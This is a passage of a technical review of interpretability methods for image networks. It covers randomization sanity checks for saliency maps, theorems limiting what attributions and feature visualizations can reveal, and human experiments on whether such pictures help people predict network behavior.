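Several later papers accept that a good explanation should depend on the weights but dispute what the experiments show about particular methods. Integrated gradients is the easiest case. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a note in which Sundararajan and Taly showed that the method passes if the test keeps the signs of the values. Adebayo and colleagues had found the same thing, so the disagreement is mainly about how to describe the result. The signs carry the information, and viewers can't see them in a map that shows only the size of each value.

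Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested whether multiplying by the input was responsible. They compared ordinary integrated gradients with a version that omits the factor (x − x̄), again randomizing an Inception network from the output down. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was roughly half that of the maps made with it. Every other method they tried that doesn't modify the gradients during backpropagation showed similar sensitivity. They recommend making maps both with and without the factor to see how much of the map comes from the input image.

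That is good advice, but the factor can't simply be dropped, because the values would then no longer add up to the change in the score. That property was a main attraction of integrated gradients. In the four-pixel example, dropping the factor would also give pixel 1 a value of 2, even though a black pixel adds nothing to the score.

They then repeated the test on BERT, a language model that they had trained further to label sentences as positive or negative. Both versions were sensitive to the weights, with similarity scores typically near zero after randomization. BERT represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, and a saliency method has to add up the values across the list to get one score per word. Unlike pixel brightness, those numbers don't form a picture that could show through in the result, and positive and negative values tend to cancel. So the same formula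 can be misleading for images but reasonably informative for sentences.

### A task that guided backpropagation passes

Yona and Greenfeld raised a more basic objection. An MNIST picture contains only a digit on a black background, so even a network with random weights will respond to the strokes. A correct map of that network might well highlight the digit, as would a correct map of the trained network. The two maps would then look alike because of the pictures, and comparing them would not test the saliency method. They suspected that ImageNet, with its large, centered objects, has a milder version of the same problem.

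They therefore designed tasks for which the two correct maps should differ:

- They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to say whether a digit was complete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to name the digit and another had to name the addition, and both reached 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of five classes. The correct label was always the class from the first group, so a network shown an espresso and a baboon had to answer "espresso". Their network reached about 77% accuracy.

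Guided backpropagation did well on all three tasks. In the pictures with two objects, its maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. In the pairs, its map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its maps for an untrained network and for one without the extra training highlighted both halves. The plain gradient did about equally well on the tasks with two objects.

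These results refute the original paper's stronger claim, that guided backpropagation never depends on the model's weights. However, the evidence consists of example maps, without the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used to check their visual impressions. The tasks also don't make the method more useful in the more usual situation, a photograph with one main object. Even if the outline of the bird fairly describes both the trained and the random network, a user can't tell from it which of the two they have. The original paper's practical conclusion therefore still holds for such photographs.

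Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that if both methods pass a carefully designed version of the test, the test gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Does a bigger change mean a better map?

Binder and colleagues argued against using the test to rank methods, as many researchers had started to do on the assumption that the more a map changes, the better it is. They began by testing maps on the first 1,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set. They replaced the 30 regions that a map marked as most important, one after another, with blurred copies and measured how fast the network's score fell. If the map is right, the score should fall quickly. By this measure guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although it does worse than all three on the randomization test.

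They offered two explanations. One is that random noise scores well, because SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, which is close to zero if either map is noise. A saliency method that drew random dots, ignoring both the photograph and the network, would therefore get an almost perfect score. The gradient of a deep network behaves a lot like noise, which could explain part of its apparent success.

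The other explanation is that randomizing from the output down leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, then no later layer can, whatever its weights are, and a faithful map should keep the lake dark throughout. Strong early activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of inputs to a unit is at least K times as active as another group of the same size, and the weights are random. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, a theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the weak group's contribution exceeds it with a probability of at most

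½ − arctan(K)/π

For K = 5 this is about 6%. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer in such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the originals. A map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network, because the network had changed only a little.

This argument is convincing for the early stages of the test, but it doesn't apply to the last stage, where all the layers have random weights, or to the X-ray comparison. Guided backpropagation failed there too. The blurring test is also flawed because blurring removes edges. A method that only traced the edges of the main object might do well on it for most networks, so guided backpropagation's high score is compatible with the original criticism. Binder and colleagues note that partly blurred photographs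 are unlike anything in the training data, and that other ways of altering the image could give different results.

They concluded that the test should be used only to check whether randomization changes the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

### The revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test so that it could rank methods. Their first revision averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the photograph before comparing it, and randomizes the layers from the input up. This removes some of the advantage that noisy methods have. Scores for the gradient and SmoothGrad got noticeably worse, while the score for guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise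 accounts for only a small part of the differences.

The second revision doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel at all. It sorts the values in a map into bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly. The score is the relative increase in entropy after randomizing the whole network:

score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

The idea is that a random network's output contains less information, so a faithful map of it should look more disordered. This version runs faster because it needs only two maps per photograph. It also reverses the original result, ranking guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad.

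The second revision, however, measures whether randomizing the weights makes the map more disordered. In the four-pixel example, the gradient map changes from (2, −1, 1, −2) to (−1, 3, −2, 1). The value at every pixel is different, so the original test would rightly register a large change. But each map contains four distinct values, so with one bin per value the entropy is the same and the score is zero. A method can therefore score zero even though its maps depend completely on the weights.

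Hedström and colleagues also checked the reliability of the tests themselves by measuring whether their results stay stable under tiny disturbances and change under large ones. A perfect test would score 1. At least one of the revisions usually did better than the original, though not always by a meaningful margin. On one group of methods applied to MNIST, the entropy version scored 0.74 and the original 0.60, but on one group applied to ImageNet, the scores were 0.577 and 0.576. In some settings, the entropy version ranked randomly generated maps slightly above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

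On the yes-or-no question, they found that the output of *every* method they tested changed to some degree when the weights did, including guided backpropagation, for which Adebayo and colleagues had reported "no change". The results seem to differ largely because of how much change each required. The test excludes almost nothing if any change is enough to pass, but if a pass requires a large change, somebody has to choose the threshold, and then the objections about noise and network architecture matter again.

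### The test in recent work

Researchers still use the test despite these problems. *REPEAT* (2024) describes it as widely used but computationally demanding, and uses the entropy version instead. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists weight randomization among the standard measures and notes that it could be applied to any kind of explanation whose similarity can be measured. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which covers the classification of satellite and aerial images, uses the entropy version alongside a test that compares the maps for two different classes. Researchers have also adapted the idea of a random control to sparse autoencoders in language models.

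*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shows a typical use of the test for a new method. The method explains why a network places two inputs, such as pictures of a bee and a fly, close together or far apart. After the weights of one layer were shuffled, the rank correlation between the new and the original map was between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the order of shuffling. The paper takes these low values as evidence that the maps depend strongly on the network. They probably do, but Binder and colleagues showed that noise also lowers the similarity, so it would help to know how well two maps from the same trained network agree when the random parts of the procedure are repeated. The low values would be good evidence if that correlation were 0.9, but would mean very little if it were 0.3.

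*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both randomization tests to networks that find and outline objects, and found that whether a saliency method passed depended more on the network than on the method. A pass on Inception v3 is therefore weak evidence that the same method would pass on a different network, and anyone who relies on a map should run the test on the network they use.

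Some recent work on saliency measures the effect of the highlighted pixels instead. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) built an image classifier whose class score is a sum of contributions from separate patches, so the map is part of the calculation and needs no gradient. They test the map by starting from a blank or blurred image, restoring the original regions in the map's order of importance, and recording how quickly the network's confidence in its label rises. They also run the test in reverse, removing the most important regions first. These measurements are closer to what a user of a saliency map wants to know, because a map can depend heavily on the weights and still highlight pixels that make no difference to the label.

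## Mathematical limits, and a check in a real network

The experiments on saliency maps cover only the networks and photographs tested. Several proofs set more general limits on what such visualizations can reveal, however good they look.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Guided backpropagation still produced clean outlines after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* shows why, starting with a network of one layer of small random filters followed by random class weights.

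A toy version uses a patch of two pixels with brightness (2, 1) and four filters: (3, −1), (1, 3), (−3, 1) and (−1, −3). The patch turns on the first two filters, which both give 5, while the other two give −5 and stay off. Suppose the network has two copies of every filter, and the class score adds one copy's activation and subtracts the other's. The score is then 0 for every picture, so no pixel affects it.

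Ordinary backpropagation correctly gives a gradient of (0, 0), because the two copies cancel. Guided backpropagation discards the negative slopes and keeps only (3, −1) + (1, 3) = (4, 2), which is the patch at twice the brightness. The map would be the same for a class with the plus and minus signs swapped.

With four filters, the match is exact only for certain patches. The paper proves that with enough random filters, guided backpropagation approximately recovers the whole input image, whatever the image and the class, while the gradient gives random noise. A filter turns on when it points roughly the same way as the patch, so the average of the active filters approximates the patch. Smaller filters reduce the number needed. About a thousand are enough for a close match when each covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colors.

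For trained weights, which are not random, the paper relies on approximations and experiments. In VGG-16, a trained ImageNet classifier, the early filters ignore patches without edges, so only part of the photograph appears in the map. That part hardly depends on the class. Over 10,000 photographs, the maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far less with guided backpropagation than with the gradient. When a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made the network label it "busby", a kind of fur hat, the gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided map hardly changed.

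This may also explain why guided backpropagation passed Yona and Greenfeld's tasks. Training determines which patches of the image the map reproduces, so the map can differ between a trained and an untrained network and still reveal little about why the network chose its label.

### Grad-CAM and the part of the image a network can't see

Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests, but it can highlight parts of an image that the network doesn't use, because it averages the slopes over a whole channel. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 at both the top and the bottom of an image, and the later layers use only the top, so the slopes are 2 and 0. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by the average slope, 1, which makes the bottom look as important as the top.

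Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this on a network similar to VGG-16. They permanently set some weights to zero so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network still had the correct label among its top five for 87.0% of test photographs. They then made images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden part, and divided the length of the map's hidden part (the square root of its summed squares) by the length of the whole map. This ratio averaged about 22% for Grad-CAM and more than 50% for a related method. Of the eight methods tested, only HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own slope, scored zero.

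They also proved that Grad-CAM can be expected to highlight unseen areas in a simpler network with random weights. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, but the experiment tested one. Few real networks have a blind strip, but their later layers may well use a channel differently in different places, and the same mistake would then be much harder to notice.

### When the values add up but mislead

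Integrated gradients has neither of these faults, and its values add up to the change in the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this property, called completeness, can limit how reliably the values can be used to infer a model's behavior.

They studied methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, the value assigned to each input depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method that compares an input with the average over a dataset, are both examples. They asked whether the values can show what happens if one input changes a little, such as whether a slightly higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan.

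Two hypothetical models use only income, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant is at 1. In the first, the chance of approval rises steadily from 0 to 0.6. In the second, it rises from 0 to 1 at an income of 0.5, then falls to 0.6. Because income is the only input, completeness requires it to get a value of 0.6 in both models. But a little more income would help the applicant in the first model and hurt in the second. The plain gradient distinguishes the two, since it is 0.6 in the first and −0.8 in the second.

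The theorem extends this to any model class about as flexible as a neural network. Any two behaviors near the input can belong to models that receive the same value, because the models can differ far away to compensate. Suppose a user relies on the value to decide whether more income would hurt. Sensitivity is the chance of answering "yes" for the least favorable model in which it would, and specificity is the chance of answering "no" for the least favorable model in which it wouldn't. Then

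specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both. The limit is weaker for nearly linear models. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that for smooth models, methods that have these properties and satisfy one more axiom equal gradient times input plus a remainder, which is zero if the model is linear.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. The gradient sometimes did much better on tables of data, such as credit applications, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the image tests involved changes to single pixels, whereas people usually read a saliency map by region.

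They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For instance, they calculate that about 20,000 runs of the model would test whether ten watermark pixels affect a prediction, detecting an effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change.

Even a map that describes the model correctly can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Suppose one sensor records a heartbeat plus electrical hum and another records only the hum. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so it relies on a sensor that contains no information about the heart. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many popular methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, that give importance to such variables. *Signal or noise?* found a related problem in networks trained to classify heart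 recordings. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds all performed well, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Each map might be faithful to its own network, but a doctor could not rely on any one of them to learn something new about heartbeats.

### What the largest and smallest values leave open

Integrated gradients reduces a model's behavior between two points to a few numbers. A feature visualization leaves out even more, because it shows only what activates a unit most. Geirhos and colleagues asked how much anyone could learn from such a picture if the method worked perfectly.

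They assumed that the viewer gets the exact inputs with the smallest and largest activations, along with both activations. For a unit whose activation f(x) lies between 0 and 1, the visualization is then

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

The viewer applies some rule D to this information to predict the activation for every other input. One simple rule is to always guess halfway between f_min and f_max, which is never wrong by more than half the range.

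The main theorem states that no rule can be guaranteed to do better. For every rule D and every function f, there is another function f′ of the same type with exactly the same visualization, and for some input x

|f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min) / 2

This holds even if the viewer knows that the function is a neural network.

An example with one input shows why. Let x run from 0, an image with nothing doglike in it, to 1, a perfect picture of a dog. One unit hardly responds until the image is almost perfect, while another responds strongly to the slightest hint of fur:

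| x | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late riser | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Early riser | 0 | 0.9901 | 0.995 | 0.9999 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1, so their visualizations are identical. A viewer who guesses that the activation at x = 0.5 is 0.5 is wrong by 0.495 for both units. Any other guess is closer for one unit and further off for the other. The viewer can't tell whether the activation there is nearer to its maximum or its minimum.

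Neither function is exotic. The late riser is

f(x) = 0.01x + 99 · max(0, x − 0.99)

which a network with two hidden units can compute, and the early riser is its mirror image, 1 − f(1 − x). Geirhos and colleagues add that showing the five or ten strongest examples would not remove the problem, because two simple functions can share all those peaks and still differ elsewhere.

### Which functions a viewer can predict

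Geirhos and colleagues worked through increasingly strong assumptions about the function:

| What the viewer knows about f | Can the viewer predict f(x), exactly or closely? | Can the viewer tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that best fits some dataset | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
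| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (its graph never bends downward) | No | No |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that a function generally has a counterpart with the same visualization but very different values on other inputs, and the viewer can't tell from the picture which of the two they have. Some predictions may still be correct.

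The late and early risers cover several rows, since both are made of linear pieces, only rise, and can be computed by a network. A low limit on the slope narrows the possible values between the endpoints. If the slope never exceeds 1.2, the value at x = 0.5 must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, while with a limit of 2 it could be anything from 0 to 1.

Convexity rules out the early riser, but not the late riser or the straight line f(x) = x. At x = 0.99, the late riser and the line differ by 0.98, so a guess can still be wrong by nearly half the range. The theorem for convex functions guarantees an error of at least a quarter of the range.

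The row for linear functions with several inputs is the most surprising. Suppose two pixels can each vary between 0 and 1, and compare 0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.01 with 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ + 0.99. Both functions are highest when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark, and lowest in the opposite case, so the visualization doesn't show which pixel matters more. Yet when both pixels are bright, the first function gives 0.99 and the second gives 0.01.

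This result depends on how the search limits the input. For the two-pixel unit in the section on DeepDream, the search limited the length of the whole image, and the resulting picture recovered the ratio of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that a constraint on the search could make linear functions predictable. But units deep in a network are far from linear.

### Comparing activations in Inception V1

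Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone can build a network whose visualizations are unrelated to its ordinary behavior. Most networks have not been tampered with, so the researchers tested an unaltered Inception V1 too.

The researchers used the units in the network's last layer because each stands for a known class. If a visualization for "airplane" shows how the network recognizes airplanes, then feeding it back in should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers, such as units for wings, as photographs of airplanes do. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each with the 2017 recipe, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. At each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images. Comparing all the photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used a sample.

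Photographs of the same class also differ from one another, so a raw correlation would be hard to interpret. They therefore rescaled it:

similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

s_vis compares visualizations with photographs of the same class, s_same compares photographs within a class, and s_diff compares photographs from different classes. If these were 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20 at some layer, the similarity score would be 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2. A score of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs from other classes do.

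The similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

Low similarity in the earliest layers is not very worrying, since a synthetic image can have odd colors and textures and still show the right object. Low similarity in the middle layers is a bigger problem, because they include units that respond to parts of objects. The rise near the end of the network is only mildly reassuring, because the search was designed to excite a unit in the last layer.

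Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the visualizations failed just because they are unusual images. They repeated the photograph comparisons with two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, so unfamiliar images do not always fail. But both photographs in each pair came from the same collection, so in this control the researchers never compared an unusual image with an ordinary one.

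They concluded that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". That conclusion is too broad for a test of ten classes in one network. The correlation also covers every unit in a layer, so a visualization could excite the few wing units correctly and still score badly because of thousands of others. A good score also wouldn't prove that a picture is accurate. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass. If its visualization is a realistic cow on grass, it will score well, and viewers will wrongly call the unit a cow detector.

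### Do trained networks behave like the worst case?

The theorems concern the worst case. They prove that misleading twins exist, but not that training often produces them. Even in the row for networks that best fit some dataset, the dataset can be constructed for the proof, so the result establishes nothing specific about networks trained on photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that the average case is open, and think settling it would require solving large problems in learning theory. They argue that their counterexamples are simple functions, which a network could easily learn. But a network that can represent a function won't necessarily learn it from training on photographs. People also predict real units' responses from these pictures better than chance, which would be unlikely if most units were as misleading as the early and late risers.

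There is other evidence that the pictures carry real information. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain responses. Earlier neuroscience had already established what some brain regions respond to most strongly. The image optimized for the face region produced a predicted response about four times as strong as a photograph of a face did. The paper warns that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. The method can therefore find the right category and still produce an input far outside the unit's normal range.

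*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) made class visualizations for several ImageNet classifiers and fed them back into the networks, which often misclassified them. On ResNet50, a 50-layer network, only 21.3% of the pictures made with the 2017 recipe were assigned to their own class, and 29.4% of those made with a newer variant. The search had raised the score for the intended class, but another class usually scored higher. Results varied a lot between networks, and the 2017 recipe reached 60% on one of them. The paper's own method matches the activations that real photographs of the class produce, rather than maximizing an activation, and 99.9% of its pictures on ResNet50 were classified correctly. That is partly by design, since the method starts from photographs of the right class.

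The theorems alone are therefore a weak reason to reject a particular picture, but they do show that confidence in it has to come from other evidence, such as how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. The results on Inception V1 and ResNet50 make this a practical concern too, because nobody had designed those networks to mislead.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore, not to confirm, and always combining them with other methods, including dataset examples. They also recommend running the activation comparison on any new visualization method.

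## Experiments with people: do the pictures help them predict the network?

The proofs by Geirhos and colleagues show how badly a feature visualization could mislead someone, but not how well people do with pictures of ordinary networks. Researchers have measured this by asking people to predict something about a network, with and without pictures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

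gain = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it)

The second term matters because people can often guess well without a picture. If they are right 80% of the time with one and 78% without, the picture adds only two percentage points.

### Which photograph excites the unit?

Borowski and colleagues tested the 2017 recipe on Inception V1. In the main version of their task, a participant saw nine reference images that activate a unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. The participant had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, activates the unit more. Guessing gives 50%. The reference images were either synthetic images or photographs from ImageNet, and a control condition had no reference images.

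The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with such networks, and covered 45 units. The second had 23 participants, 10 of them experts. It covered 80 units from five layers, including 20 units from the first experiment.

| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
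| One strong, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

Participants in the first experiment scored close to 50% without any reference images. Synthetic images raised their scores by roughly 30 percentage points and photographs by roughly 40. Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline, which anyone can produce by running a dataset through the network and sorting the results.

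Experts did no better than lay people. Participants scored slightly higher on nine units that the researchers had hand-picked for being easy to interpret, but the difference was not significant for synthetic images or photographs separately, and it was small when the two were combined. The experiment had few people and units, so this small difference is only modest evidence that published examples were not wildly unrepresentative.

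One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage as references because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. That seems right for anyone using the pictures to understand a photo classifier, but the experiment can't show which kind of reference would better help people predict responses to other images, such as drawings.

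The synthetic images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the search at the photographs' activation level, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. For these units, the method produced recognizable content only at activations far above those from photographs.

The scores are upper bounds, because Borowski and colleagues designed the task to maximize performance. In the first experiment, the strong test photograph came from about the top 110 of 50,000, and the weak one from the bottom 20. Participants could also choose correctly with a wrong idea of the unit. For example, a unit might respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, as Cammarata now says of some supposed dog units. If the references show dogs and the test offers a dog and a beach, a participant who thinks the unit detects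 dogs will still pick the right photograph. Telling the two descriptions apart would take a harder pair, such as the front of a car and a dog seen from behind.

### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of synthetic images argued against the baseline on the grounds that photographs show things that merely occur together. If a unit responds to photographs of dogs, a viewer can't tell whether it is responding to the eyes, the faces or the fur. An optimized image is supposed to isolate the cause.

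In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether the pictures help people predict a unit's activation. They took photographs that strongly activate a unit and made two copies of each, one with a plain square placed where it lowered the activation most and the other with the square where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. For a unit that responds to dogs' heads, for example, the right choice is the copy in which the head is visible.

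The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers and 18 units of Inception V1. Participants who saw synthetic images were right 68% of the time, and those who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Three alternatives gave 66 to 67%: photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The synthetic images therefore improved accuracy by about eight points over no images, but had no clear advantage over the alternatives.

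Without references, people using common sense were right 60% of the time. The researchers also tested simple rules that ignore the unit. Always choosing the copy with more of the main object visible gave 63%, and so did choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer area. Seeing what the unit responds to therefore added only about five points over these rules.

The two lead authors, who had designed the task, also took it and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the crowdworkers' low scores. Scores tended to rise when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

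The squares covered about 16% of the image, often too large an area to separate a dog's eye from its face. Synthetic images might still help with such finer distinctions. But this experiment did not support a main argument for making them, which was that they reveal causes better than photographs do.

### Would better pictures help more?

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) blamed the image-generation method, which produces noisy results for many newer networks. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. Their alternative, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at its average over natural photographs and adjusts only the positions, so the search can't fill the image with fine-grained noise.

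Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 recipe in a version of the covering task. In a pilot with 42 people, those who saw no pictures were right 83% of the time. The less harmful square had often landed on the background, so participants only had to choose the copy in which the object was visible. Without this control group, the researchers could easily have credited the pictures for a similar score. They then moved the less harmful square onto a different object or another part of the same one.

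The main study analyzed 174 people's answers about three networks. All the units were in the output layer, where each stands for a class such as broccoli or cowboy boot. Fel and colleagues reported differences in log-odds, which convert to odds ratios for a correct answer. The last column shows the accuracy those ratios imply for someone who would be right 60% of the time without pictures.

| Pictures | Odds compared with no pictures | Accuracy, starting from 60% |
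|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipe | 1.3 times (not significant) | 66% |
| MACO with less important areas faded out | 2.0 times | 75% |
| MACO without fading | 2.5 times | 79% |

Both versions of MACO did significantly better than the 2017 recipe. The estimate for the recipe is close to the 2021 study's, though only one of the two estimates was significant.

These results are encouraging for MACO, but no group saw real photographs as references. The study therefore can't show whether MACO beats photographs, which did better than the older recipe in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. Output units are also a special case because their classes already have names. The broccoli unit's label already tells us that it has something to do with broccoli, although activation maximization might reveal that it also relies on the plate.

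### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

By 2023, image networks were much larger and more accurate than Inception V1. Some researchers hoped their units would be easier to understand, because a network with more units might not have to mix several features in one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the two-photograph task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), with over 1,900 crowdworkers and 767 units from nine networks. The networks had from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million.

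With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception V1, and the newest designs did slightly worse. People did better with photographs than with synthetic images on every network tested with both. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of about ten points between networks, so it could have missed a smaller benefit of scale.

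They also made the task harder for two of the networks, both versions of ResNet-50. Participants had to compare photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations with equally moderate ones from the other end, instead of comparing the most extreme photographs. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, but about 12,000 of ImageNet's training photographs activate it more. Scores fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to 50% when they were synthetic.

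This is worse for feature visualization than the gap between 82% and 92%, because it suggests that for these networks the pictures were informative about only a tiny fraction of the photographs a unit responds to, as critics of showing only the maximum had feared. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task was unfair, because photographs that activate a unit moderately might do so for different reasons than those that activate it most strongly. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top. That makes a sudden change in behavior less likely, but a unit that responds to both cats and cars could have a smooth distribution too. Even if the reasons do differ, someone using the pictures would have the same problem. The main limitation is that the researchers didn't run the harder task on Inception V1, the network for which the recipe had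 originally been tuned.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing all of Inception V1's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For a test photograph *q*, the program averages its similarity to the strongly activating references E₊ and to the weakly activating ones E₋, then takes the difference:

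Δ(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋)

The estimated probability of choosing correctly between the strong photograph q₊ and the weak one q₋ is

p = σ(k · [Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)])

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *k* is a constant fitted to a small share of the human results. For example, suppose the strong photograph has a similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while the weak photograph has 0.35 and 0.40. The two differences are 0.20 and −0.05. Since the first is larger, *p* is above one half and the program favors the right answer. A unit's score is its average *p* over 20 such pairs.

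The scores correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that was possible given the noise in the human data. The researchers also used the program to pick 42 units that should be especially easy and 42 that should be especially hard in each of two networks. When 236 new participants took the test, they did much better on the units the program had rated as easy.

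The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. Inception V1 scored highest, and more accurate networks tended to score lower. The best-known pictures of units come from Inception V1, so they are not a reliable guide to how interpretable other networks are. In an exploratory comparison, the researchers found no systematic difference between a network's original units and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

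The program predicts people's scores well by comparing how images look, without identifying what a unit detects. A high score may therefore mostly mean that the photographs at each end of a unit's range resemble one another. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to color. Scores rose sharply during the first pass through the training data and then declined. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that units first learn simple features, such as colors and shapes, and later replace them with more complex ones.

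So a score above 50% doesn't show that a picture has revealed anything the network learned. To show that, an experiment would need to compare trained units with units from a random network, much as the randomization tests do for saliency maps. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces related automatic measures, including one of how clearly a unit's examples share a theme, and compares them with people's judgments. Such measures make it easier to find units with a clear theme, but even the clearest theme may be a wrong description of what the unit responds to.

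### Can people use saliency maps to catch mistakes?

A saliency map is about one prediction, so the natural test is whether it helps people guess that prediction or notice that it is wrong. In *HIVE* (2021), Kim and colleagues studied whether explanations help people notice wrong predictions, with nearly 1,000 participants. They tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations. The explanations made people trust predictions even when they were wrong, and didn't differ enough between right and wrong predictions for people to tell which were which.

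A convincing saliency map can be worse for a user than no explanation if it leads them to accept wrong predictions as readily as right ones. If a classifier is right about 70 photographs out of 100 and the map leads someone to accept 90% of its predictions, whether right or wrong, that person will accept 27 of the 30 mistakes. Accuracy improves only if the map makes people more suspicious of wrong predictions than of right ones.

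*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, since different people can mean very different things by the same number. It also criticizes HIVE for hiding information that some of the classifiers use, such as how strongly a part of the photograph matches a stored example. These criticisms concern classifiers that compare photographs with stored examples, so they do little to weaken the result for Grad-CAM, which doesn't work that way.

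Other experiments have had mixed results. Borowski and colleagues summarized a number of them in an appendix:

- Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2017) found that Grad-CAM and attention maps did not help people.
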